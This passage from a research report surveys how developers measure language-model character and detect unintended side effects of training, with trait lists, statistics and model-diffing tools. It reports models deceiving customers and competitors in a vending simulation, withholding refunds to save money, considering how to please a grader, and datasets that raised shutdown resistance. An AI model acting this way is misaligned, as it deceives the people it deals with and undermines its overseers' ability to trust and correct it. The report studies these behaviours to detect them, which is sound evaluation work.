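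The comparison also can't show how much of the dishonesty came from the business training, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in other ways. Results from later models suggest that removing that training was not a lasting fix for Claude's conduct in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, tested in June 2026, as a step back towards the earlier models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 gave customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5's reasoning was that leaving refund requests unanswered would save money and had no clear penalty.

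A standard honesty score gave no warning when Opus 4.7 came out. The MASK test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives the results for several Claude models:

| Model | MASK honesty rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
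| Claude Mythos | 95.4% |

A developer who compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessor would have seen a small improvement. Mythos tied for the highest score in the table, yet it was one of the models that Andon Labs caught behaving deceptively. Each MASK prompt calls for a single answer, while Vending-Bench involves thousands of decisions in which a lie can earn money. A high MASK score appears to be weak evidence of how a model will behave in Vending-Bench.

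Anthropic also runs a much broader automated audit. One model tests the model under study in about 2,600 sessions, drawn from some 1,300 scenarios, and a judge scores its behavior on several dozen dimensions. Seven of these concern misleading users, including deceiving them, leaving out important facts and failing to disclose careless work. In Vending-Bench, the model lies mostly to customers and competitors rather than users, so its lies might not affect most of those seven scores.

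The audit has a general entry for misaligned behavior that might cover such lies. An entry for "deceives third parties to reach a goal" would target them more directly, if the scenarios gave the model something to gain by lying. The trait "ethical" would be a poor substitute if the test only asked the model what it would do, as in Zeng and colleagues' study of 53 traits.

Andon Labs noticed a difference in the models' reasoning that even an accurate count of lies would miss. When the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude with competitors, it cited ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 seemed more worried about punishment and was often aware that it was in a simulation. Both would get the same score for refusing, but a model that behaves well because it fears punishment may behave differently when it expects none.

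People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release also reported that it sometimes told users to go to bed, which Anthropic calls "a strange recurring issue". None of the audit's dimensions describes this habit.

### Predicting side effects from training data

Developers could add a test for a side effect before release if they could foresee it by reading the training data. But some side effects have little to do with the data's subject. For example, training on insecure code can lead to broad misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. An auditor could at least see that the code was insecure, but Ye and colleagues are concerned with data that looks like ordinary training material.

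In one study, 25 machine learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 datasets. Each dataset raised the rate of at least one of eight behaviors in a small model. The behaviors included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and responding as if in the 19th century.

1. Each researcher read nine datasets. One was an attention check that openly showed one of the behaviors.
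2. The researchers saw ten examples from each dataset and could open all 150.
3. For each dataset, they chose the behavior that they thought it would produce and rated their confidence.

Four people failed the attention check, which left 21 researchers and 168 predictions. The same datasets also went to a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How Ye and colleagues counted a correct answer | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
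|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviors that the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior that the dataset was meant to produce | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

With eight options and one correct answer, a random guess is right 12.5 percent of the time. After the study, the team found that many datasets produced several of the behaviors, and they accepted any of these as correct. A typical dataset then had about four correct answers, which raised the average chance of a correct random guess to 50 percent.

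The researchers did only slightly better than chance by either measure, even though they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and looked beyond the first ten examples about a third of the time. They were more accurate when they felt more confident, but they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

The model's score of 86 percent is less impressive than it looks because, according to Ye and colleagues, 67 percent of the datasets made the small model more likely to resist shutdown. Giving that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored 67 percent, which is higher than the researchers scored. When the model missed the intended behavior, it usually gave this answer too. Its score of 57 percent on the stricter measure is better evidence of skill, because it is more than four times the chance rate.

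Both the researchers and the model also had a list of eight behaviors to choose from, which a developer looking for an unknown side effect would not have. In a harder version, a different model read datasets from the full collection of 6,575 and described four possible side effects of each in its own words. A judge found that none of the four matched the actual behavior for 19 percent of the datasets. This is promising for automated prediction, although having four guesses makes a partial match much easier.

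The datasets are synthetic and small, unlike those that companies use. Their effects are often modest and sometimes disappear when the team retrains the model. The team wanted effects that readers would not expect, so the researchers might do better on data that nobody had chosen for this purpose. They might also do worse, because a company's training data is far too large for anyone to read in full.

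Reading the data would have helped more with some of the three releases than with others. The sycophancy was the easiest to foresee, because rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings obviously encourages it to please people, and OpenAI's staff already knew about the risk.

The goblins were much harder to predict. A reader of the Nerdy prompt could have guessed that the model would use more whimsical language, but nothing in the prompt suggests goblins. They came from a quirk in how the reward scored answers, and there were no answers to examine until the model wrote them during training. Developers could have found the quirk then by comparing the words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, much as OpenAI did later.

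Ye and colleagues describe the business data for Opus 4.7 as ordinary-looking and irrelevant to the side effect. "Irrelevant" seems too strong, because training a model to succeed in business against agents that try to cheat it could plausibly teach it to bluff. A careful reader might have added a test for deception in negotiations, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Anthropic also described the training only briefly and didn't say which behavior it rewarded.

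In reinforcement learning, developers can read what the model does during training as well as the tasks it receives. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarize several hundred thousand of Opus 4.8's training transcripts and flag anything surprising or concerning. In about one episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 considered how it might please a grader without serving the purpose of the task. Anthropic found this before release and ran further tests to see whether it affected the model's behavior.

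## How the lists were chosen and how well they cover an intended character

A list can measure only the traits its writers include, so the choice of traits matters as much as the scoring method. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had a written policy against sycophancy but no release test for it. The table compares the main inventories for language models.

| Inventory | Trait pool | Size | Selection rule | Scoring | Scope, according to the developers |
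|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | None named | 144 words | Judgment; no rule given | Pairwise choice, Elo | "Not comprehensive" |
| Findeis and colleagues | Research papers, online discussion, automatic searches | 40 traits | Literature and judgment | Judge compares two responses | "Necessarily incomplete" |
| Zeng and colleagues | Published research in four domains | 53 traits | Literature and judgment | Judged responses, with and without steering | Distinct traits, not necessarily independent |
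| Lu and colleagues | Suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4 | 240 traits | Judgment, then elicitation | Internal activations | Probably incomplete |
| *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | 499 crowd-sourced scales | 385 scales | Spread of human ratings, then elicitation | Internal activations | "Comprehensive" |
| Lee and colleagues (TRAIT) | Two human questionnaires | 8 traits | Literature | Multiple choice | The Big Five and three antisocial traits |
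| Contreras | 240 statements about 12 habits | 100 statements, 5 factors | Statistics | Self-report | Behavior already documented in models |

### Judgment, literature, elicitation and statistics

The quickest way to choose a list is by judgment. Researchers write down words that seem useful, sometimes with a language model's help, and stop when the list looks broad enough. Wood, Nye and Saucier (2010), in *Identification and measurement of a more comprehensive set of person-descriptive trait markers*, discuss a set of 100 descriptions that Jack Block drew up with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Block wanted the set to describe any personality, healthy or ill, but it probably has too many clinical terms. Similarly, a list by people who study language models may include too many terms for faults they already know.

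Choosing traits from the literature makes each entry easier to defend, because somebody has already reported the trait. It also excludes traits that nobody has reported yet, such as a fondness for goblins before late 2025.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, used an especially strict rule of this kind. They started from the same crowd-sourced scales as *Implicit Personality Representations*, each running between two opposite words such as "relaxed" and "tense". They kept the 40 scales with at least one end that exactly matched an adjective on Goldberg's 1992 list. The rule suited their purpose of giving characters a profile with a known relation to the Big Five, but it leaves almost no room for traits outside the Big Five and excludes scales that use only synonyms of the listed adjectives.

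Selection by elicitation keeps the traits that a model will act out on request, while statistical selection keeps those whose scores meet a numerical condition. The statistical result therefore depends on which people or models supplied the scores. Both methods need a larger pool of traits to start from.

### Cutting a large pool down

The crowd-sourced pool comes from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters from 1 to 100 on each scale. The version that *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* uses has 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters. The researchers kept a scale if it met three conditions:

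1. At least ten characters have an average rating of 30 or below, and at least ten have an average of 70 or above.
2. The scale describes a disposition or a kind of behavior, as opposed to age, build, occupation or the like.
3. Both ends are usable as text in a prompt, which rules out emojis.

The filter reduced 499 scales to 414. Every remaining scale has clear examples at both ends, but the filter did not test whether scales were important or overlapped. A language model applied the second condition, and not very strictly, since "Coke–Pepsi" and "Greek–Roman" were still on the final list.

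The researchers then dropped 12 scales for lack of suitable test scenarios, which left 402, and another 17 because the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave too few strong answers at one end of the scale or the other. The number that survived this second cut depended heavily on the prompt. It was 385 when the prompt named both the trait and a character known for it, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, but only 255 when the prompt named the trait alone.

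What can be elicited depends partly on the prompt, and the researchers attribute some of the difference between the two prompts to safety training. On 54 scales with a morally harmful end, the trait-only prompt produced too few harmful answers for 18, while the prompt with a character produced enough for all 54. But the trait-only prompt lost 147 scales in total, so this kind of refusal can explain only a small part of the loss.

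Wood and colleagues instead wanted a procedure for building inventories that try to measure the many ways people vary, not just the major ones covered by Big Five tests. They wanted it to leave as little as possible to the researchers' taste. They took 700 people's self-ratings on the 504 common adjectives that Saucier had collected, and grouped words whose ratings rose and fell together.

They ran three clustering algorithms, since each draws the boundaries differently, and these found 55, 81 and 62 clusters. They kept a cluster if it recurred across algorithms and contained at least three words that correlated with each other at roughly 0.3 or more. They then split one large cluster and merged some similar ones, which left 61. Each cluster is represented by two words, such as "outgoing" and "sociable".

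This method is designed to cover a broad vocabulary. It keeps "truthful, honest" as one of its 61 clusters because its rule does not refer to the Big Five, whereas Karl and Fischer's rule removed "honest".

Because each cluster required three words, a trait for which English has only one or two common words can be left out. Only 302 of the 504 adjectives ended up in a cluster. The seven factors that Wood and colleagues found among the clusters closely matched the seven that Saucier had found among the single words, except that a factor for traditional attitudes replaced the one with words like "evil" and "vicious". The missing factor would be especially useful to someone looking for malice in a language model.

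A recent method tries to do without a dictionary. Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, look for traits in records of people working with AI. The traits describe the users, but the same steps would work on a model's responses:

1. A language model reads each session and writes up to five observations about the user's behavior.
2. A clustering program groups the observations by meaning, a language model names each group, and the program merges similar groups into candidate traits.
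3. A judge scores every session from 1 to 5 on every candidate, and the researchers average the scores for each user.
4. A program picks ten traits one at a time, beginning with the candidate whose scores vary most between users.

After the first pick, the program chooses the candidate with the highest value of

priority = variance / (1 + average absolute covariance with the traits already picked)

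Suppose the program has already picked "verbose". The candidate "wordy" has a variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.9 with "verbose", so its priority is 1.0/1.9 = 0.53. The candidate "curious" has a variance of only 0.6 but no covariance with "verbose", so its priority is 0.6/1 = 0.60, and the program picks it over "wordy". The formula favors traits that differ widely between users, but lets a trait that differs less rank higher if this avoids picking nearly the same trait twice.

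But the result depends on the units. If the judge's scale ran from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, every variance and covariance would shrink to a sixteenth of its value. The 1 in the denominator would then be much larger than the covariance, "wordy" would score 0.059 against 0.038 for "curious", and the program would pick two near-synonyms. Using correlations in the denominator would weaken this dependence, because correlations have no units, but candidates with large variances would still have an advantage.

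Like Contreras's retention rule, the formula would never select a fault that all models share, because it has no variance. The formula can also favor a trait that the judge scores erratically, since errors add variance. In a small check on ten of the traits, two experienced tutors agreed moderately with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.45) and less well with the judge (0.23 and 0.34).

### Content: does some listed trait register each statement?

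Researchers can test how well any of these lists covers an intended character in at least three ways. The most direct is to go through the constitution statement by statement and calculate the share of statements that at least one listed trait covers.

The table matches statements in the flourishing constitution from Open Character Training to the 144 words. The matching is this report's own illustration, not a published result. A narrow match requires a word that describes much of the behavior in the statement. A broad match also accepts a general word whose score would probably change if the behavior did.

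| What the constitution calls for | Statements | Closest listed words | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness and honesty, even when the truth is harsh | 1 | direct, blunt | 1 | 1 |
| Avoiding middle-of-the-road views | 1 | assertive, balanced (reversed) | 1 | 1 |
| Seeing several perspectives but opposing unethical or mistaken views | 1 | nuanced, critical | 1 | 1 |
| Giving facts about risky activities without promoting them | 1 | factual, cautious | 1 | 1 |
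| Love of humanity | 1 | loving | 1 | 1 |
| Helping with the legal reading of a request | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Assuming that the user means well | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Putting humanity's good before its own interests and desires | 3 | ethical | 0 | 3 |
| Avoiding harm and long-term or existential risk | 3 | protective, cautious | 0 | 3 |
| Promoting human welfare and doing what is best for humanity | 2 | ethical | 0 | 2 |
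| Total | 15 | | 5 (33%) | 13 (87%) |

The 144-word list covers between a third and seven-eighths of the intended character, depending on how loosely the reader matches words to it. Even the narrow column overstates the coverage. "Direct" captures only half of the opening statement, and the list does not include "honest", "kind" or "helpful".

The content test fails because it rewards vague words, as the broad column shows. A list containing only "good" would score close to 100 percent. Norman threw out purely evaluative words for much the same reason. The score for "ethical" may fall because a model stops caring about humanity's long-term future or because it becomes ruder, and the score doesn't show which.

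A second weakness is that the test checks only for what the constitution mentions. A list could cover every statement in the constitution and still miss a habit that no one intended or thought to forbid, such as bringing up goblins.

Researchers can ask people for descriptions and measure how far apart the words are in meaning, instead of relying on one reader whose judgment may be too generous. Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021) did this in *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces* for the words that people use when judging strangers' faces. They collected trait words from earlier studies and represented each word's meaning as 300 numbers that a neural network had learned from 600 billion words of text. They then removed words that were too similar, unclear or rare, leaving 100 traits.

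To check the list's coverage, Lin and colleagues asked other people to describe the faces in their own words. All but two of those words, "moving" and "round", were closer to their nearest listed trait than listed traits are to each other on average. That is a lenient standard, because similar words had already been removed from the list. But 85 of the volunteered words were already on the list, which is better evidence that it covers how people describe faces.

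The study also shows that using a short list can change the conclusions. The 100 traits produced four factors: warmth, competence, femininity and youth. When the researchers analyzed only 13 of the traits, matched to those in an older, well-known study, they reproduced that study's two factors. Another 13 gave the three factors of a different study. Similarly, Saucier notes in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* that the evidence for both the Big Five and the six-factor model had come from fairly narrow selections of personality words. With wider selections in seven languages, six factors recurred, and the existing six-factor model captured their content better than the Big Five did.

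### Discrimination: do the scores tell two characters apart?

A developer choosing between two constitutions needs an inventory on which the resulting models score differently. Scores on the 144 words differed even between the flourishing and loving personas, which are similar.

Chance alone will also produce some differences between any two models' scores. In the 144-word test, the standard error of one score is about 19 points at best, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 19 × √2 = 27. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a gap of 53 points counts as significant, and about seven of the 144 words would show a gap that large by chance even if the two models had exactly the same character. Correcting for 144 comparisons raises the gap needed for significance to about 96 points. A simpler safeguard is to score each model twice and check that its two profiles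 resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's.

The pair also has to be hard to tell apart. Saim and Jiang chose 50 fictional characters to differ as much as possible on their 40 scales. That was sensible for a study of how personas affect choices, but almost any list could separate such characters.

A list can pass this test and still describe both characters badly. The word "poetic" alone might distinguish a model that speaks in rhyme from one that does not, but it would not measure whether either model tells the truth. The test also misses traits that the two characters share. If later training made the flourishing and loving models equally deceptive, their scores could remain as far apart as before.

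Scores may also separate characters by how they talk but miss how they behave. *Implicit Personality Representations* tested this with lines spoken by 256 fictional characters whose names had not been used in building the trait directions. It ran each character's lines through the model to get a profile on all 385 scales, then compared the profile with people's ratings of the character. The correlation had a median of 0.33 and was positive for about 95 percent of the characters.

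In one failure, Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, but people rate him as a spontaneous joker. In another, Little John's blunt lines made him seem cold, but people see him as a warm companion. A similar failure for a chatbot would be a model that sounds considerate in every answer but takes careless risks when it acts as an agent.

### Redundancy: do the listed traits predict one left out?

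An inventory doesn't need to include every trait word, because a listed trait indirectly covers a missing one if the two nearly always vary together. To test this, researchers score a group of models on both the missing trait and the listed ones, then calculate how much of the missing trait's variance the listed traits explain.

With two listed traits, the share explained is

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

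Here *a* and *b* are the missing trait's correlations with the two listed traits, and *c* is the correlation between the listed traits. Suppose a list has room for two of the three traits "warm", "kind" and "formal", where "warm" and "kind" correlate at 0.9 and each correlates at −0.3 with "formal".

If the list has "warm" and "formal", the missing trait is "kind", so *a* is 0.9 and both *b* and *c* are −0.3:

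R² = (0.81 + 0.09 − 0.162) / 0.91 = 0.81

If the list has "warm" and "kind", the missing trait is "formal", so *a* and *b* are −0.3 and *c* is 0.9:

R² = (0.09 + 0.09 − 0.162) / 0.19 = 0.09

Listing "warm" and "formal" leaves 19 percent of the variance in kindness unexplained, while listing "warm" and "kind" leaves 91 percent of the variance in formality unexplained. The first pair is obviously better, but the best choice of words is often not obvious in a list of 144.

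Even 19 percent matters, because the typical error in predicting kindness is √0.19, or 0.44, of its standard deviation. If models' kindness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, two models with the same warmth and formality could easily differ by 6 points in kindness.

A Big Five score is a tolerable substitute for asking about kindness but a poor one for asking about honesty, at least in people. In the self-ratings that Wood and colleagues analyzed, one questionnaire's agreeableness scale correlated at 0.67 with "kind-hearted, caring" but at only 0.38 with "truthful, honest". Agreeableness therefore explains 45 percent of the variance in kindness and 14 percent of the variance in honesty. Conscientiousness was the next best predictor of honesty, with a correlation of 0.25.

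The 385 trait directions in Qwen overlap heavily. Two components account for 59 percent of their variance, and 21 account for 90 percent. A much shorter list could still miss some traits entirely, because these percentages are averages across all the traits. If every trait had equal variance, the remaining 10 percent would equal the whole variance of about 38 traits. The 21 components could then predict every other trait perfectly and fail to predict those 38 at all. Researchers should therefore report the worst-covered traits along with the average.

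This test also works only for missing traits that somebody has thought of and measured, because it needs their scores. Its correlations describe the models in the sample and may not hold after further training.

### Short lists and long ones

The computation needed to add a trait depends on the scoring method. Feedback Forensics needs little more, because its judge votes on many traits at once. Ikram and colleagues call the judge separately for every trait in every session, to keep one score from influencing another, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the list. Persona vectors need even more computation. For *Implicit Personality Representations*, the model wrote 150 answers for each end of each scale, or about 120,000 answers for 402 scales.

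With a fixed budget, a longer list means less precision per trait. Each of the 144 words appears in about 347 comparisons. A list of 385 words would need about 67,000 judgments (385 × 347 / 2) to match that, instead of 25,000. Findeis and colleagues considered a similar tradeoff, in which the judge would vote three times and only unanimous votes would count. This raised agreement with people on which response was more factually correct from 64 to 78 percent, but the improvement was small for most traits and the cost tripled, so they used a single vote. A developer who cares mainly about factual accuracy might prefer 13 traits with three votes each.

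Longer lists also call for stricter significance tests, but the effect can be small. In Feedback Forensics, going from 40 traits to 400 would raise the minimum number of pairs for a rare trait from 12 to 15.

Overlap can be useful as well as wasteful. Wood and colleagues used two near-synonyms for each cluster because agreement between them shows that the measurement is stable. The average reliability of these two-word scales was 0.76. If "methodical" and "systematic" rise together, the change is more believable than if only one does.

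When a list has only a few broad traits, opposite changes within a trait can cancel out. Wood and colleagues cite two reviews of research on extraversion that found sex differences in opposite directions, probably because women tend to score higher on sociability and men on assertiveness, so the result depends on which one a questionnaire emphasizes. Similarly, a chatbot that became friendlier but more timid could keep the same extraversion score.

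Comparisons across years require the same trait list and the same judge. When Findeis and colleagues switched judges, the new ranking of ten models on a typical trait correlated at 0.83 with the original, compared with 0.93 from resampling the same judge's data. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than small differences in their scores.

A fixed list goes out of date. *An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* compares a new catalogue of words with earlier ones and finds that the earlier ones included "eremitic" but lacked "adaptable", "charismatic" and "perfectionist". Two of the three missing words are among the 144. A list for language models may go out of date faster, since a new model can have a habit that nobody has seen before.

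How easily researchers can extend a list depends on how they score it. In the Elo test, the average over all words is fixed, so adding a word changes the scores of the old ones and breaks the comparison with earlier years. In Feedback Forensics, adding a trait doesn't affect the strength scores of the other 40, provided the judge scores the new trait in a separate reading. If the researchers have kept the old responses, the judge can score those for the new trait too, even when the model that wrote them is no longer available.

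## How a trait outside the list can change unnoticed

A developer has no score for an unlisted trait, so they can detect a change in it only through listed traits that usually vary with it. Researchers estimate those correlations from existing models. But new training can reward behavior that none of those models had learned, so the correlations may no longer hold.

### The predicted part and the remainder

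We can split the change in an unlisted trait into a part that the listed traits predict and a part that they don't:

change in unlisted trait = b₁ × change in trait 1 + b₂ × change in trait 2 + ... + remainder

The weights b₁, b₂ and so on come from a regression on existing models, as in the redundancy test.

Suppose the company in this report's opening example has data on 30 earlier chatbots. Among them, each extra point of verbosity went with 0.8 more invented sources per 100 answers, and each extra point of sycophancy with 0.5 more. The company now adds a reward for answers that cite sources, without checking that the sources exist. Verbosity stays at 6 and sycophancy at 4, but invented sources rise from 2 to 9 per 100 answers:

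7 = 0.8 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 7

The change falls entirely in the part of the trait that the regression leaves unexplained. The regression could have explained 90 percent of the variance among the earlier chatbots and still have failed here, because none of them had learned to invent sources for a reward. Such correlations can carry over poorly. In Contreras's questionnaire, for example, the scales were highly consistent across 25 models, but mostly not across repeated runs of a single model.

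Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain how a reward can teach a trait that nobody intended. They treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness and safety. If the concepts are independent, the best possible result of training is

log p(new) = log p(old) + (1/β) × sum of the concept scores + constant

Here p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Some concepts are in the sum only because raters happened to prefer answers that had them, and training strengthens these along with the intended ones.

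A small share of the training data can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In one experiment, Bhalla's team rewrote the training answers to 5 percent of the prompts so that they mentioned goblins. The resulting model discussed goblins in half of its responses to one set of test prompts.

### Tuning a constitution against the scores

The risk grows when developers use the scores to guide training. Maiya and colleagues suggest using their Elo scores to adjust the wording of a constitution, and they revised their own constitutions after testing early models.

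Suppose a developer trains a model on each of 20 versions of a constitution and keeps the one that scores best on the listed traits. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. An unlisted trait that is unrelated to the scores could end up higher or lower. If the trait has a correlation of −0.3 with the scores, the chosen version will average 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations worse on it, and the developer will see only the improvement on the listed traits.

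Training a model for one trait can weaken another. For example, training Qwen on the loving constitution lowered its score on the goodness constitution. After many rounds of tuning, high scores on the listed traits may mostly reflect that the developer selected for them.

### Rare habits

If a habit appears in a share *p* of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

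A habit that occurs in 0.1 percent of responses has a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 500 samples. It takes about 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95 percent. Findeis and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare ten models, which is enough to measure formatting but not to reliably detect a habit this rare.

One example doesn't establish a habit. A rare trait needs at least 12 pairs, all pointing the same way, to pass the significance test in Feedback Forensics. If the trait appears in 0.1 percent of responses, finding 12 examples would take about 12,000 prompts on average. If 500 responses contain no examples, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. At that scale, a habit in 0.1 percent of responses would appear half a million times a week even if each user sent only one message.

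These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what users send, but some habits appear only with unusual prompts. Bhalla and colleagues searched a preference dataset for groups of prompts on which it taught distinctive behavior. These groups often made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. After training on that dataset, their model more readily accepted users' speculative ideas about physics and added more links to answers on sensitive topics.

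A habit that is rare at one stage of training can also spread later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning. If a behavior appears in a share π of answers and has an average advantage *g* in reward over the alternatives, then

growth in log-odds = constant × g × π × (1 − π)

Growth is slow at first because training can reinforce only answers that the model gives. If *g* stays constant, the formula implies that a habit takes nearly ten times as long to go from 0.1 to 1 percent as from 1 to 10 percent. So a developer could find almost no trace of a habit late in training and still release a model in which it is common.

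Exaggerating the difference between two models can make a rare habit easier to find. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes logit-diff amplification, which extends the change in the odds of each next token. Suppose the odds of "goblin" against an ordinary word are 1 to 10,000 in the old model and 1 to 1,000 in the new one. Another tenfold increase raises them to 1 to 100.

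The paper uses this method to bring back failures that fine-tuning had suppressed, but the method works in either direction. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that too large a step makes the text incoherent and too small a step may not bring out the behavior. The amplified text also doesn't directly show how often the habit occurs in the real model.

### False alarms and control runs

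Testing many traits causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Even if none of the 144 words has changed, tests at a 5 percent threshold will flag about seven of them on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁴⁴, or less than 0.1 percent.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as in Feedback Forensics, gives 0.00035. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05 × k/144, and accept the first *k* results. If ten traits have p-values below 0.0034, all ten pass. If the tests are independent, no more than 5 percent of the accepted changes will be false on average. That rate is reasonable in a search for side effects, since the developer can check each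 result on new prompts.

A real difference can have nothing to do with what the training data taught. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found this in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, which studies how a student model picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them becomes more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

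As a control, the researchers also trained students on data from a teacher with no such instructions. The students' probabilities of naming particular animals still shifted. Some rose, some fell, and some spiked and then returned towards their starting point. The probabilities fluctuated more for animals that a model was more likely to name before training, with correlations of 0.83 for training on math reasoning and 0.87 for number sequences. Part of this is expected, because a probability near zero has little room to move.

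The shifts largely canceled out across animals and models. On the math data, the average change was −0.17 percentage points in the control runs and +3.32 when the teacher had a preference. But a developer checking one trait in one model can't rely on that average. The better comparison is with a control model trained the same way on data unrelated to the trait, like the control adapter in *Persona Cartography*.

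Developers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports some runs in which a trait grew stronger over successive rounds of fine-tuning, but changing only the seed generally removed the effect. A control run and a few repeats are affordable for a small adapter, but they would multiply the cost of post-training a frontier model.

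### A fixed core and a rotating sample

One inexpensive remedy is to keep a fixed core of traits and add a new random sample from the trait pool at each release. Suppose the pool has 500 words, the core has 100, and each release adds 40 of the other 400. Each word outside the core then has a 10 percent chance of being in the next sample. If five near-synonyms outside the core would each reveal a change, the chance of drawing at least one is about 41 percent. A developer who never repeats a sampled word will test all 400 in ten releases.

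The rotating sample also makes tuning less of a problem, because nobody can adjust a constitution to suit words that the developer hasn't drawn yet. But the method can find only traits that the pool has words for, and a pool of English adjectives is unlikely to include a word for mentioning goblins. The developer must also keep the old model or its responses in order to score that model on the new words.

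### Letting a language model propose the traits

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) and VibeCheck work without a fixed list of traits. In both, a language model reads pairs of responses and proposes differences, which the tool then tests. Both tools helped supply candidates for the 40 traits in Feedback Forensics.

Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI and VibeCheck on 1,000 comparisons from MultiPref, once with experts' votes and once with non-experts'. They found possible gaps in the 40-trait list: level of detail (from ICAI), and completeness and technical complexity (from VibeCheck).

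However, neither tool produced the same trait name in both runs. VibeCheck returned "Safety Considerations" for the experts and "Safety Awareness" for the non-experts, and the names alone don't show whether these are the same trait. Its scores also have a different scale in each run. Findeis and colleagues have an interest in showing their own toolkit's advantages, but the names clearly don't match.

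Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a similar method:

1. Two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users.
2. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs.
3. A program groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as that one model uses more tables.
4. A judge tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

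They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The method identifies features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

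Both methods failed on a version of Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect, but they missed the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't show how many real differences the methods miss.

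Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a blind test and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model then reads the hypothesis and a new answer, and judges which of the two models the answer fits better. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

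| What researchers did to the model | Prompts about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Texts to complete (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained it on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Edited ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removed knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A fixed test can miss much of what changes when a model's facts are edited. The edited model's yes-or-no answers to a standard set of personality questions barely changed. But in free-form answers, it drifted towards topics such as Albania and the Soviet Union, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. One of the edits concerned the capital of Albania, which probably explains the drift in topics but not the greater willingness to justify harm or deception.

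In the Harry Potter row, the results depended heavily on the prompts. A developer who used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects, but the text-completion prompts produced vaguer and less accurate answers. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method may miss rare failures because it examines typical responses. A hypothesis can pass even if parts of it are wrong, as long as it helps tell the models apart.

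### Finding a change in the model or its training data

Developers can compare models' logits, the scores that determine the probability of each next token, as well as their responses. Kocher and colleagues run the old and new models on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose scores rise most often. In tests on models with deliberately planted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases, although the researchers had not chosen any text to bring them out.

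The method can also pick up accidents of training. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes and commenting code. A variant of the method that groups related tokens found words for both subjects, but also a group of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. A fondness for goblins should be easy to find this way, but flattery may be harder because it has less vocabulary of its own. The method also requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of models with different designs, but recommends this comparison only as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns".

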